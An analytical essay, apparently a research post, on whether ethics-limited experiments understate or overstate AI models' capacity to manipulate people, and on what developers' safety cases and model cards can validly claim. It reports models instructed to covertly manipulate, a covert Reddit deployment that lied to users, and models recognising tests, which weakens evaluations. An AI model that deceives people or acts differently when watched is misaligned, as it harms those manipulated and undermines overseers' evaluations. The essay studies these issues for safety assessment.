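Both studies compared one manipulative model with another, so they don't show that restraint makes no difference. Sabour and colleagues told even the hidden-goal version to consider each person's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and gave it that person's personality scores. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both conditions. Even their instructions to manipulate were milder than they could have been. They note that in simulated dialogues they could prompt the model to behave more adversarially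 than was acceptable with people.

The low stakes matter more, because they could hide a large effect of telling a model to manipulate. When participants have a dollar or nothing at stake, an ordinary sales pitch is enough to make them prefer one invented supplement to another. But when a request is clearly against someone's interests, a persuader runs out of honest arguments for it, and fear, guilt or false urgency may be the only things that work.

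Persuasion could also be weaker at higher stakes, since people may become more suspicious when they have more to lose, and obvious pressure might then backfire. King says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, on which people might be more susceptible, but that has not yet been tested.

Sabour and colleagues also screened out people who reported mental or physical health conditions or were undergoing treatment. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful financial choices, so the screening may well have removed some of the most susceptible people. Manipulative tactics that have little effect on an average healthy volunteer could have a large effect on someone who is depressed or dependent on the chatbot for company.

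### The elicitation gap

Researchers may also underestimate a model because their test didn't bring out everything it could do with more effort. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all when it could try repeatedly.

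The gap for persuasion is smaller but well documented. In large political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues increased persuasiveness by up to 51% through post-training, which is further training after a model's main training, and by up to 27% through prompting. If an untuned model moves people by 8 points, a 51% gain would raise that to about 12. Any study that uses a model as its developer supplies it, with one hastily written prompt, will probably miss some of its persuasive capability.

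The health results in the Google DeepMind study depended heavily on the prompt. Given only a covert goal, the model flipped the beliefs of 41% of participants, slightly fewer than the 46% who flipped after reading the cards. When the researchers told it to manipulate, the figure rose by 14 percentage points to 55%. A team that had used only the milder prompt would have found the chatbot no more persuasive than the cards.

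Safety training could be one reason the model did badly on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that guardrails on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation duller. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale for how knowledgeable the model seemed, the version with only a covert goal scored 2.8 on health, 4.1 on finance and 4.3 on public policy. People also found it more repetitive on health. If guardrails were the cause, retraining the model to remove them would probably produce a larger effect than the study found.

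Other evidence casts some doubt on this. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request they tested, even on extreme subjects, without special tricks to get around its safeguards. Safety training does not seem to restrict such a model much. But the study measured whether models try to persuade, not whether anyone changes their mind, and a model may comply but argue badly. The health cards' strong performance could also explain much of the result, even if guardrails had no effect.

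A developer can narrow the elicitation gap. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators may have access to versions of a model without safety training, or may be able to train a model specifically for the dangerous capability. They also argue that evaluators studying human misuse need only consider what people could get the model to do, which may be less than its full potential. Evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a government with specialist staff.

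For persuasion, though, ethics review widens the gap between measured and worst-case capability. The best way to make a chatbot good at getting people to hand over their savings is to let it try thousands of times and train it on the attempts that succeed. A criminal gang can do this with real victims. Researchers can train a model on political chats or hypothetical purchases, but they cannot know how much better it would become with practice on real victims.

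### Picking the largest estimate

Poor elicitation makes a lower bound lower than it needs to be, but the bound is still true. Random error can make it false by pushing it too high. This is a particular risk when researchers try many prompts, topics or groups of people and report the largest effect, as they naturally would when looking for a worst case.

Suppose a team tests eight persuasion strategies that all have a true effect of exactly 5 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so chance typically throws it off by about that much. The largest of the eight estimates will be nearly 8 points on average. If the team reports "at least 8 points" as the lower bound on what the model can do, it is counting 3 points of chance error as capability.

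The team can correct for this by testing the winning strategy again on new participants, because the second result will not have been picked for being high. If it cannot run another test, it can report the lower end of an uncertainty range widened to account for the number of estimates. In the example, subtracting two and a half standard errors from 8 gives a lower bound of about 3 points, which is true but well below the real effect.

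This correction makes little difference to the strongest finding from Google DeepMind. The largest of the 24 odds ratios is 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance, and a cautious correction for choosing the largest leaves a lower bound of about 3.2. But for policy donations, the odds ratio for the model told to manipulate is 1.25, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.58, so even before any correction the data are compatible with the model having had no effect on giving.

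### Bounding the cases nobody can test

The subset argument concerns a maximum, but a regulator may want to know how many people would comply with a harmful request overall. Researchers can use a permitted experiment to bound that number too, by assuming nothing about the people and situations they cannot test. Statisticians call this partial identification because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value.

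Imagine that a regulator lists all the cases it cares about, each a particular person receiving a particular request. Researchers can ethically test 60% of them, and in those cases 5% of people comply. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nobody would have complied without the model. If *q* is the unknown rate of compliance in the other 40% of cases, then:

overall compliance = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × *q* = 3% + 0.4*q*

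Overall compliance lies between 3%, if nobody in the untested cases would comply (*q* = 0), and 43%, if everyone would (*q* = 100%). The 40-point width of this range comes entirely from the untested cases, so recruiting more participants of the permitted kind does not reduce it.

The lower end is 3%, not the 5% that the experiment found. For 5% to be a lower bound on overall compliance, people in the untested cases must be at least as likely to comply as people in the tested ones. Assumptions like this can shrink the range a great deal:

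| Assumption about the untested cases | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 43% |
| People are at least as likely to comply | 5% to 43% |
| People are at least as likely to comply, but at most six times as likely | 5% to 15% |
| People are no more likely to comply | 3% to 5% |

Ethics review keeps out vulnerable people, who are easier targets, but it also keeps out requests that would ruin someone, which people are less likely to accept. Most people will refuse to hand over their life savings even if they would happily give up a $3 bonus. It therefore isn't obvious whether compliance in the untested cases would be higher or lower than in the experiment, and researchers can't settle this by looking more closely at the cases they are allowed to test.

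Real ranges would be even wider. If the 5% came from a sample of 400 people, the true rate in the tested cases could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, which widens the overall range to roughly 2% to 45%. The regulator would also have to estimate the share of cases that can be tested, which the example assumes is 60%. The calculation also assumes that people who comply in an experiment would do the same outside it. If they would comply only a fifth as often, the rate in the tested cases falls from 5% to 1%, and the lower bound on overall compliance is only 0.6%.

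## Whether permitted experiments could overstate the danger

Someone who gives up a $3 bonus in a study may be much harder to persuade at home, where nobody has paid them to listen and no ethics board has approved the request. In that case, the experiment exaggerates the danger. Ethics rules can therefore raise the measured persuasive effect as well as lower it. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it ensures a fair comparison only within the study.

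### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of the permitted treatment on the people who took part: if researchers could repeat the random draw many times with the same people, their estimates would average out at the true effect. Imagine that we could see how four people would rate a statement both with and without the chatbot:

| Person | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
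|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Cal | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Dee | 60 | 65 | 5 |

The true average effect is 10 points. There are six ways to choose two people for the chatbot and leave the other two as controls. If Ann and Ben get the chatbot, the estimate is 50 − 55 = −5. If Cal and Dee get it, the estimate is 60 − 35 = 25. The other four draws give 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5. A single experiment this small can be badly wrong, but the average of all six estimates is exactly 10, so choosing at random does not bias the estimate up or down.

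This holds regardless of how persuasion works, as long as the two groups stay comparable and participants don't influence one another. For example, if people who dislike the chatbot quit before the final question, those who remain are more agreeable and the estimate is too high.

For the figure to carry over to the cases that a regulator worries about, much more has to be true:

- **People.** Either the effect is the same for everyone, or the researchers know which characteristics change it and can adjust for them. Suppose a chatbot moves trusting people by 16 points and distrustful people by 4. A study with equal numbers of each finds an average of 10, but in a population that is 80% distrustful the average is 6.4. Reweighting the results corrects this, but only for kinds of people who were in the study.
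- **Acts.** The effect on the act that researchers measured has to predict the effect on the act that matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but it also asks whether effects on attitudes correlate with effects on behaviour. If they don't, studies that measure only attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do.
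- **Stakes.** The effect has to stay the same as people have more to lose, or change in a way that researchers can predict.
- **Circumstances.** People outside the study have to encounter the persuader, pay attention to it and trust it about as much as the participants did.

Psychologists discuss these conditions under the name of ecological validity, which Orne (1962) defines as appropriate generalisation from the laboratory to situations outside experiments.

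### Paying people to listen

Researchers pay participants in persuasion experiments, who have agreed to talk to a chatbot. Outside experiments, a chatbot has to get people's attention first. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 got a response from only 1.7% of them.

If such a chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points and had no effect on anyone else, its average effect on the targeted voters would be 0.17 points. An experiment on paid volunteers would measure a 10-point effect, which is almost sixty times too high for predicting an election. At the same response rate, though, a fraudster who sent a million messages would still start 17,000 conversations. The low response rate limits how many people a chatbot can harm, but it doesn't protect those who reply.

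*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared a captive audience with a more natural one. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

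Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. For political opinion, Kalla's study is stronger evidence than any comparison with election results, because it has a control group. But the covert figure depends on both how often people discussed the policy and how much each discussion moved them. People who never raised the subject were not exposed to any persuasion, so the average effect could be small even if each discussion had a large effect.

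An AI system doesn't have to compete for people's attention when they already rely on it for the task at hand. The Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA, in *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* ("AI is imperceptibly manipulating our decisions"), describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code assistant to evaluate an invented farming programme. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which of two defensible methods each assistant would favour. Analysts switched methods in 60% of cases when the assistant argued against their initial preference, and in 6% when it agreed. The researchers had strengthened the assistants' positions, and the analysts had little to lose by switching between two reasonable methods. Even so, an assistant may influence a decision that a user has brought to it much more than a political view that rarely comes up.

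### Trusting that the study is safe

In *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, Orne and Holland (1968) raised a more basic objection to experiments on dangerous acts. They criticized Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which many volunteers followed instructions to give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. Orne and Holland argued that participants know a responsible scientist won't let anyone come to serious harm, so an experimenter who calmly tells them to continue while the victim screams is also signaling that the victim is fine. They compared the participant to a volunteer at a magic show who releases a guillotine blade over someone's neck, perhaps nervously, but without expecting it to hurt the person.

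In one study, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told people to throw fuming nitric acid at another person. Five of six deeply hypnotised participants did it, but so did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also picked up a snake they knew to be poisonous and took a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers. The researchers' colleagues, who were not taking part in an experiment, all refused to do any of these things. Participants said afterwards that they had never doubted the researchers would protect them from serious harm, and the researchers had in fact protected them.

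Charles Holland then ran a version of Milgram's experiment and questioned the participants carefully. Three quarters said they had not really believed the deception. He had told a separate group beforehand that the shocks were only a tenth of the strength shown on the machine, and this group's obedience did not differ significantly from the others'. They also looked just as anxious, so neither obedience nor visible distress could show who believed the danger was real. Asking participants may not reveal this either, unless the interviewer is persistent. Orne and Holland describe a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide their suspicions to avoid spoiling the data and researchers have little reason to press them.

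Making an experiment's requests look more dangerous can be a poor way to study worst-case persuasion, because participants may trust the researchers to protect them. Suppose a chatbot in a university study asks participants to transfer their life savings. The more ruinous the request looks, the more confident they can be that the university will not let the transfer happen, so high compliance might show only that people trust universities. Google DeepMind's health experiments could have a milder version of this problem, since participants could reasonably assume that the researchers would not send them a harmful supplement.

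The objection is weaker when participants lose something real, since a person who gives up a bonus loses money whatever they believe about the study. People also trust others outside the laboratory. Orne and Holland themselves mention that we take the pills a doctor prescribes and let mechanics repair our brakes without checking either. If someone trusts a medical chatbot as much as their doctor, an experiment may only slightly exaggerate the chatbot's influence on them.

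Russell (2024) concludes that Milgram's obedience studies were highly unethical but methodologically valid, and that they remain relevant outside the laboratory because of his unethical practices. On that view, a study that avoided those practices would be less relevant.

### Cheap agreement and weak opinions

Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, so they may do it to be agreeable, or because they have just heard several arguments on one side and none on the other. Studies of behaviour reduce this problem but don't remove it, because participants can lose only a little. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the 2026 study in which AI systems raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. The donations were fractions of a pound, and Linch doubts that success at this scale would carry over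 to ordinary decisions about giving.

Harmless topics are also often ones people haven't thought much about. Smithsonian magazine reports an experiment in which American voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two towards Trump. Brewminate's copy of the article reports that chatbots moved opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. We would expect this pattern if people defend firm views more stubbornly. But candidate ratings in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points on average, so effects are not always small, even in important national elections.

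Debriefing can also inflate results, because researchers who correct a false belief at the end of a single session can measure only the immediate effect of the persuasion. Much of that effect might have faded without the correction, as much of GPT-4o's did in the large political experiments of 2025. A belief that fades within days will do little harm unless the person acts on it quickly.

### Adding up the errors

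Other effects of the ethics rules can make experiments understate the danger. Ethics review keeps out the most vulnerable people and limits how long and how ruthlessly a chatbot can try to persuade someone. Consent can also put participants on guard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which surveyed people in the UK in July 2026, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. A consent form can therefore lower the measured effect by warning people, though it can also raise it by securing their attention.

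Suppose a study finds that a chatbot increases the share of participants who hand over a small bonus by 10 percentage points. A regulator wants to know how much it would increase the share of a fraudster's targets who hand over $1,000. Each difference between the two situations multiplies the effect by some factor, which is below 1 if the study overstates the effect and above 1 if it understates it. A sceptic and a pessimist might guess as follows:

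| Difference outside the study | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the target to listen | × 0.2 | × 0.8 |
| The loss is large, and no researcher is there to prevent it | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| No consent form puts the target on guard | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| The fraudster picks vulnerable targets and spends weeks on them | × 2 | × 5 |
| **All four combined** | **× 0.12** | **× 3** |
| **Effect outside the study** | **1.2 points** | **30 points** |

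The same experiment overstates the danger eightfold under the sceptic's assumptions and understates it threefold under the pessimist's. These numbers are invented, but we can't determine from the experiment itself which column is closer to the truth.

Permitted research can narrow the ranges in some of the rows, such as how many people answer an unsolicited message and how much a warning reduces persuasion. Suppose researchers found factors of 0.5 and 1.2 for these, which multiply to 0.6. The study would then understate the danger if the other two factors multiplied to more than about 1.7, and overstate it if they multiplied to less. But those other two factors depend on large losses, vulnerable people and long deceptions, so it would still be unknown whether the study overstates or understates the danger.

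Whether permitted experiments overstate the danger also depends on what is being estimated. For worst-case persuasive capability, the relevant person may well have answered the fraudster's message. If the estimate covers only people who answer, the first row no longer applies, and the sceptic's estimate rises to 6 points and the pessimist's to 37.5.

### The missing effects of 2026

Chatbots out-argued expert humans in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. In the autumn of 2026, three commentators argued that chatbots were not changing minds in public life, or at least not on the scale that the experiments suggest.

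In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it is a modest advantage for a supposedly superhuman persuader.

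Writing for the research group Forethought in October, Linch ranks current AI persuasion somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking, but Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI persuasion has had little reach or impact, and is moderately uncertain. Because the ranking also covers mass persuasion, building relationships and inventing religions, a model could win almost every ten-minute argument and still rank below a professional.

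Some of Linch's evidence suggests that permitted experiments understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of a human comparison group. Researchers in Zurich then covertly used the same model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it reached about the 98th percentile of real users. One figure comes from contractors' ratings and the other from a live forum, so the difference can't be attributed to secrecy alone. But the covert accounts also lied freely, for example by posing as a rape victim, and people who consent to an experiment wouldn't normally encounter such lies.

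Tadepalli makes the boldest claim of the three, that success in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it supporting Republicans, who lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

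This is weak evidence about chatbots, because a video advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. Many of the advertisements were also ridiculous. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which well-known Democrats hide in a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". The polling argument is weak too, since nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them. If the advertisements had gained Republicans one point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it.

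Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is mainly about reach. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many operations that OpenAI has documented used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. This shows that propagandists struggled to find an audience, but not what would have happened if they had found one.

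The campaign that texted voters is a better comparison with the experiments. Its 1.7% response rate supports the view that attention is the main obstacle. But 10% to 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged with the chatbot for an hour or more, compared with an average of nine minutes in the 2025 political experiments. Tadepalli restricts the argument to politics and social media, so it doesn't address what a chatbot could do to a lonely person who replies to a fraudster.

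### Why little visible use is weak evidence

Persuasion could be rare in public because models are less persuasive outside experiments. Other possible reasons are that safeguards stop misuse, that few people have seriously tried it, and that nobody notices when it works. Researchers quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* raise several of these possibilities. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says that some attempts to influence the midterms may have been stopped quietly while others went unnoticed, and that the targets have reasons to keep silent.

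The lack of visible effects should reassure a regulator more if dangerous models would be likely to produce them. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that current models are dangerously persuasive outside the laboratory, and that harmless models would have no visible effects. If dangerous models would have a 90% chance of producing visible effects, seeing none lowers the chance of danger to about 9%. If they would have only a 30% chance, seeing none lowers it to about 41%.

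Refusals by the models are unlikely to explain the lack of visible political persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots assigned to persuade people about immigration and the minimum wage agreed to do so in every conversation. Monitoring by companies might explain more, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up dedicated election units after the US government cut its own teams. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that it was too early to say whether election safeguards had worked. Researchers could test this by comparing persuasion operations on monitored services with those using models run on people's own computers. If both fail equally often, monitoring is probably not the reason.

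Lack of deployment should become a less plausible explanation over time. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026, according to CNA, so campaigns adopt AI quickly when they think it might help. They have used persuasive chatbots much less. If chatbots are as cheap and effective as the experiments suggest, their use should spread before the 2028 election. Campaigns could randomise which voters receive a chatbot's messages, and report separately how many reply and how much the messages change those voters' opinions.

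To estimate how many operations go undetected, two teams could search independently. If one team finds 40 operations and the other finds 30, with 12 in common, the second team has found 30% of the first team's cases. Its 30 cases are therefore probably about 30% of all operations, which puts the total at about 100, of which the two teams together have missed 42. With 28 in common, the estimated total would be only 43, and they would have missed about one. This method fails for operations that neither team could see, such as those in private messages. Researchers also depend on social media companies for the data, which Saifuddin calls problematic. For fraud, they could ask a random sample of people about their losses instead of relying on reported cases.

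A variation on Kalla's experiment could test whether persuasion itself is weak outside the laboratory. Researchers could randomly vary how often the covert chatbot raised the policy, instead of waiting for users to mention it. If attitudes moved much further when the chatbot raised it more often, the original effect was probably small because the subject seldom came up. If attitudes barely moved even when the chatbot raised the policy every day, people are probably harder to persuade in ordinary use than paid experiments suggest.

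## What a reassuring result can rule out

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even if they cannot tell whether their experiments overstate or understate the danger. When the results look mild, they tend to reason that the model lacks a dangerous capability because it did not show one in testing. Researchers call this an inability argument. It is one way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

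*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will mostly be inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. It says that making these arguments mostly involves justifying the danger thresholds and showing that the tests are internally valid and that their results hold outside the test setting. If models keep improving, they will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will have to argue instead that the capability won't lead to unacceptable harm.

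Google DeepMind's policy includes the inability argument. If a model reaches none of the company's thresholds, the company considers the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

### The hidden premise

An inability argument works only if the test would have revealed the capability in a model that had it. *Safety Cases* (2024) divides this premise into several parts. First, a red team, acting as attackers, works out how someone could use the system to cause unacceptable outcomes. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of the real attack could also do. The model must fail these tasks even after training on them, and the training must bring out what the model can do. The model must also remain incapable while in use, and the red team must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of attacks.

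Dangerous persuasive ability is hard to rule out because models succeed at the proxy tasks. If a chatbot moves opinion by ten points, or gets more people to stake a bonus, its developer can argue only that it doesn't persuade people enough to cause severe harm. Supporting that argument requires knowing how large an effect in a permitted experiment would signal severe harm outside it, which no permitted experiment can establish.

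xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model that did fail its proxy task, a game called MakeMeSay. In this game, one AI model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older and smaller Grok model. xAI reasons that a model that does badly at such a simple form of manipulation is unlikely to have advanced persuasive abilities.

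That follows only if a model needs the skills of the game to manipulate people. A fraudster has to win trust and invent a reason to send money, and a model could do both well even if it is bad at codewords. Grok 4.20's score is also surprisingly low. Grok 4, an earlier model, won 13% of its games, but Grok 4.20 beat it on seven of the eight other tests of dangerous capabilities that xAI reports. The drop may reflect chance or poor elicitation rather than a real loss of ability.

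### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much the hidden premise matters. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would flag 45 of the harmless models and pass the other 855.

If the test detects danger one time in five, it also passes 80 of the dangerous models. Of the 935 models that pass, 80 are dangerous, or about 8.6%. If the test detects danger nine times in ten, only 10 dangerous models pass, and they make up about 1.2% of the 865 that do. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of danger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

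P(dangerous after a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, so a pass tells the developer nothing.

For some capabilities, developers can measure a test's detection rate by running it on a model they know is dangerous. For example, they could train a model to hack and check whether their cybersecurity test flags it. Nobody has a chatbot known to persuade people to ruin their lives, and an ethics board would not let researchers confirm that they had built one. Researchers therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate the detection rate for worst-case persuasion.

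Repeating a weak test helps if each repetition has an independent chance of detecting danger. About thirteen independent passes on a test that detects danger one time in five provide as much evidence of safety as one pass on a test that detects it nine times in ten. But permitted experiments mostly exclude the same people and requests. Suppose that 80 of the 100 dangerous models are dangerous only in conditions that no review board allows. Even if unlimited testing caught the other 20, those 80 would still pass along with the 900 harmless models, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous would never fall below 8.2%.

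Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would lower the detection rate further. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's October 2026 model shows much more awareness of tests, with mixed evidence on whether this affects the results. In xAI's automated safety audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested 9% of the time, and the company notes that the model may also have recognised tests without mentioning them.

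### The rule of three

Some harms either happen or don't, and a developer may be able to report that none occurred. Suppose that 3,400 people talk with a model and none of them comes to serious harm. (In Google DeepMind's 2026 study, roughly that many people talked with Gemini 3 Pro when it had instructions to manipulate them.) The true rate of harm could still be above zero. If each person has a chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that all 3,400 escape it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,400 times. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, we set this chance to 5%:

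(1 − *p*)^3,400 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,400 ≈ 0.09%

At any higher rate, a study of this size would find at least one case more than 95% of the time, so 0.09% is the 95% upper limit. More generally, if a large study of *n* people finds no cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

If 100 million people used the model, the limit would correspond to about 88,000 of them. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but a study of 3,400 people cannot show that. Lowering the limit to 1,000 people in 100 million would require a study with no cases among 300,000 participants, about four times as many people as took part in the large political experiments of 2025.

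Company tests before a release can be much smaller. In the 610-person study that Google DeepMind used to assess Gemini 3 Pro, 421 participants were in the chatbot condition and 189 read flashcards. With no cases among 421 people, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.7%, or 7 in 1,000. A group of 421 would include nobody susceptible to the imaginary model B, which ruins one user in 1,000, about 66% of the time.

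The calculation also assumes that researchers would notice every case. Someone might act on a chatbot's advice a week after the study ends, when nobody is checking. If researchers noticed only half the cases, the upper limit would double to about 176,000 people in 100 million.

### When the harm could not have happened

Even these limits are too reassuring for most persuasion experiments, because the rule of three applies only if every participant had a real chance of coming to harm. When researchers never ask for more than a $3 bonus, nobody can lose their savings, however persuasive the model is. A dangerous model and a harmless one would both produce no cases of lost savings, so a developer who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should still think so afterwards, even if the experiment had 34 million participants.

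A large test can also measure something other than persuasion. Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful. That is evidence about what the model will write, but it puts no limit on how many people those replies would radicalise, because the testers did not show them to people whose beliefs might have changed.

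Leaving out vulnerable people causes a similar problem. Suppose that 1% of the model's 100 million users are highly vulnerable and that the study excluded everyone like them. The 0.09% limit then applies only to the other 99 million, or about 87,000 possible victims. The study sets no limit for the remaining million, so the overall upper limit is about 1.09 million people, twelve times the original figure. Recruiting more participants of the same kind would reduce only the 87,000. The model could ruin one in ten of the vulnerable users without the study detecting any of them, and those 100,000 victims would exceed the apparent limit from the rule of three.

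The rule is more useful for harms that can occur in a permitted study, such as distress severe enough to make a participant quit. It can also help rule out a model that seriously upsets ordinary people in a short conversation. But the thresholds mostly describe dangers that involve larger losses or more susceptible people.

### Safety margins

Developers can allow for what their tests miss by setting the alert threshold well below the danger threshold. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls this gap a "safety buffer", and Google DeepMind relies on it to cover any progress before the next regular test.

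To justify such a margin, a developer needs to know at what level of capability the danger begins, how much models might improve between tests, how much more other people could get out of the model, and how far chance could have lowered the result. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk.

Suppose it begins once a model could move people by 30 points in a permitted experiment. The measured effect might be 2 points too low by chance, the next model might gain 3 points, and better elicitation might multiply the effect by 1.5, roughly the largest gain from extra training in the 2025 political experiments. A model that scores 15 points could then have a true effect of 17, its successor could reach 20, and a determined user could raise that to 30. The alert threshold should therefore be 15 points.

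But if danger begins at 15 points, the same reasoning puts the alert threshold at 5, and many current models have already passed it. The developer can estimate the sampling error, the rate of progress and the elicitation gap from data. But ethics review prevents anyone from measuring whether danger begins at 15 points or 30, and the size of the margin depends on that.

Cybersecurity evaluators can make tests harder until a model fails. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's cybersecurity test, up from 6 for the previous generation, and crossed the alert threshold. The company then tried it on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. It solved none of them from start to finish, which was evidence of a remaining gap between the model and the danger threshold. If a model crossed the alert threshold for manipulation, the equivalent next step would be an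 experiment with higher stakes or more vulnerable people, and ethics review would soon stop it.

The rate of progress on persuasion is easier to study. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest odds ratio for changing beliefs, relative to material not generated by AI, was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. This gives the company some reason to expect slow growth. But the ratio would also stay the same if the experiment could no longer detect improvements, for example because everyone who could easily change their mind about a low-stakes topic had already done so.

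A developer could show that a new model is no more persuasive than one already in wide use, without having to work out where the danger begins. If the older model has caused little harm, the new one probably won't cause much either. But small increases can add up over several releases. Suppose each new model raises the share of people who change their minds by 5 percentage points, starting from 50%. A study with 421 people per model would fail to find a statistically significant difference between one model and the next about seven times in ten. After four releases, the share would be 70%, even if each model had looked much like the last. Comparing every model with the same baseline, such as Google DeepMind's flashcards, makes the total increase easier to spot.

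Companies can also move the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company initially could not rule out that it had reached the danger threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, did not reach the alert threshold under a revised framework that the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. The revision may well be an improvement, but it means a newer model can be below an alert threshold without being less capable. The company acknowledges in its framework that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

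### How developers word their conclusions

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* usefully proposes that an outside reader of these reports should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety. Google DeepMind's conclusions on manipulation partly meet this standard. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro "did not reach the alert threshold", a modest claim about a test result. But neither that model's card nor the report on Gemini 3 Pro gives a figure for the threshold. In the larger 2026 study, which may have used different outcome measures, the highest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 4.76. Readers can't tell whether a figure like that would have triggered an alert.

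The same table gives the verdict "CCL not reached", meaning the model is below the danger threshold. This claims more than the tests support, because they included neither severe harm nor high stakes. The tests could have only slightly changed the company's experts' estimate of how likely severe harm was. Whether the company should instead have said that it "cannot rule out" the danger threshold, as it first did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, therefore depends on what that estimate was before testing. A better-supported verdict would be that the model changed beliefs and minor behaviour about as much as its predecessor did, and that the tests could not measure severe harm.

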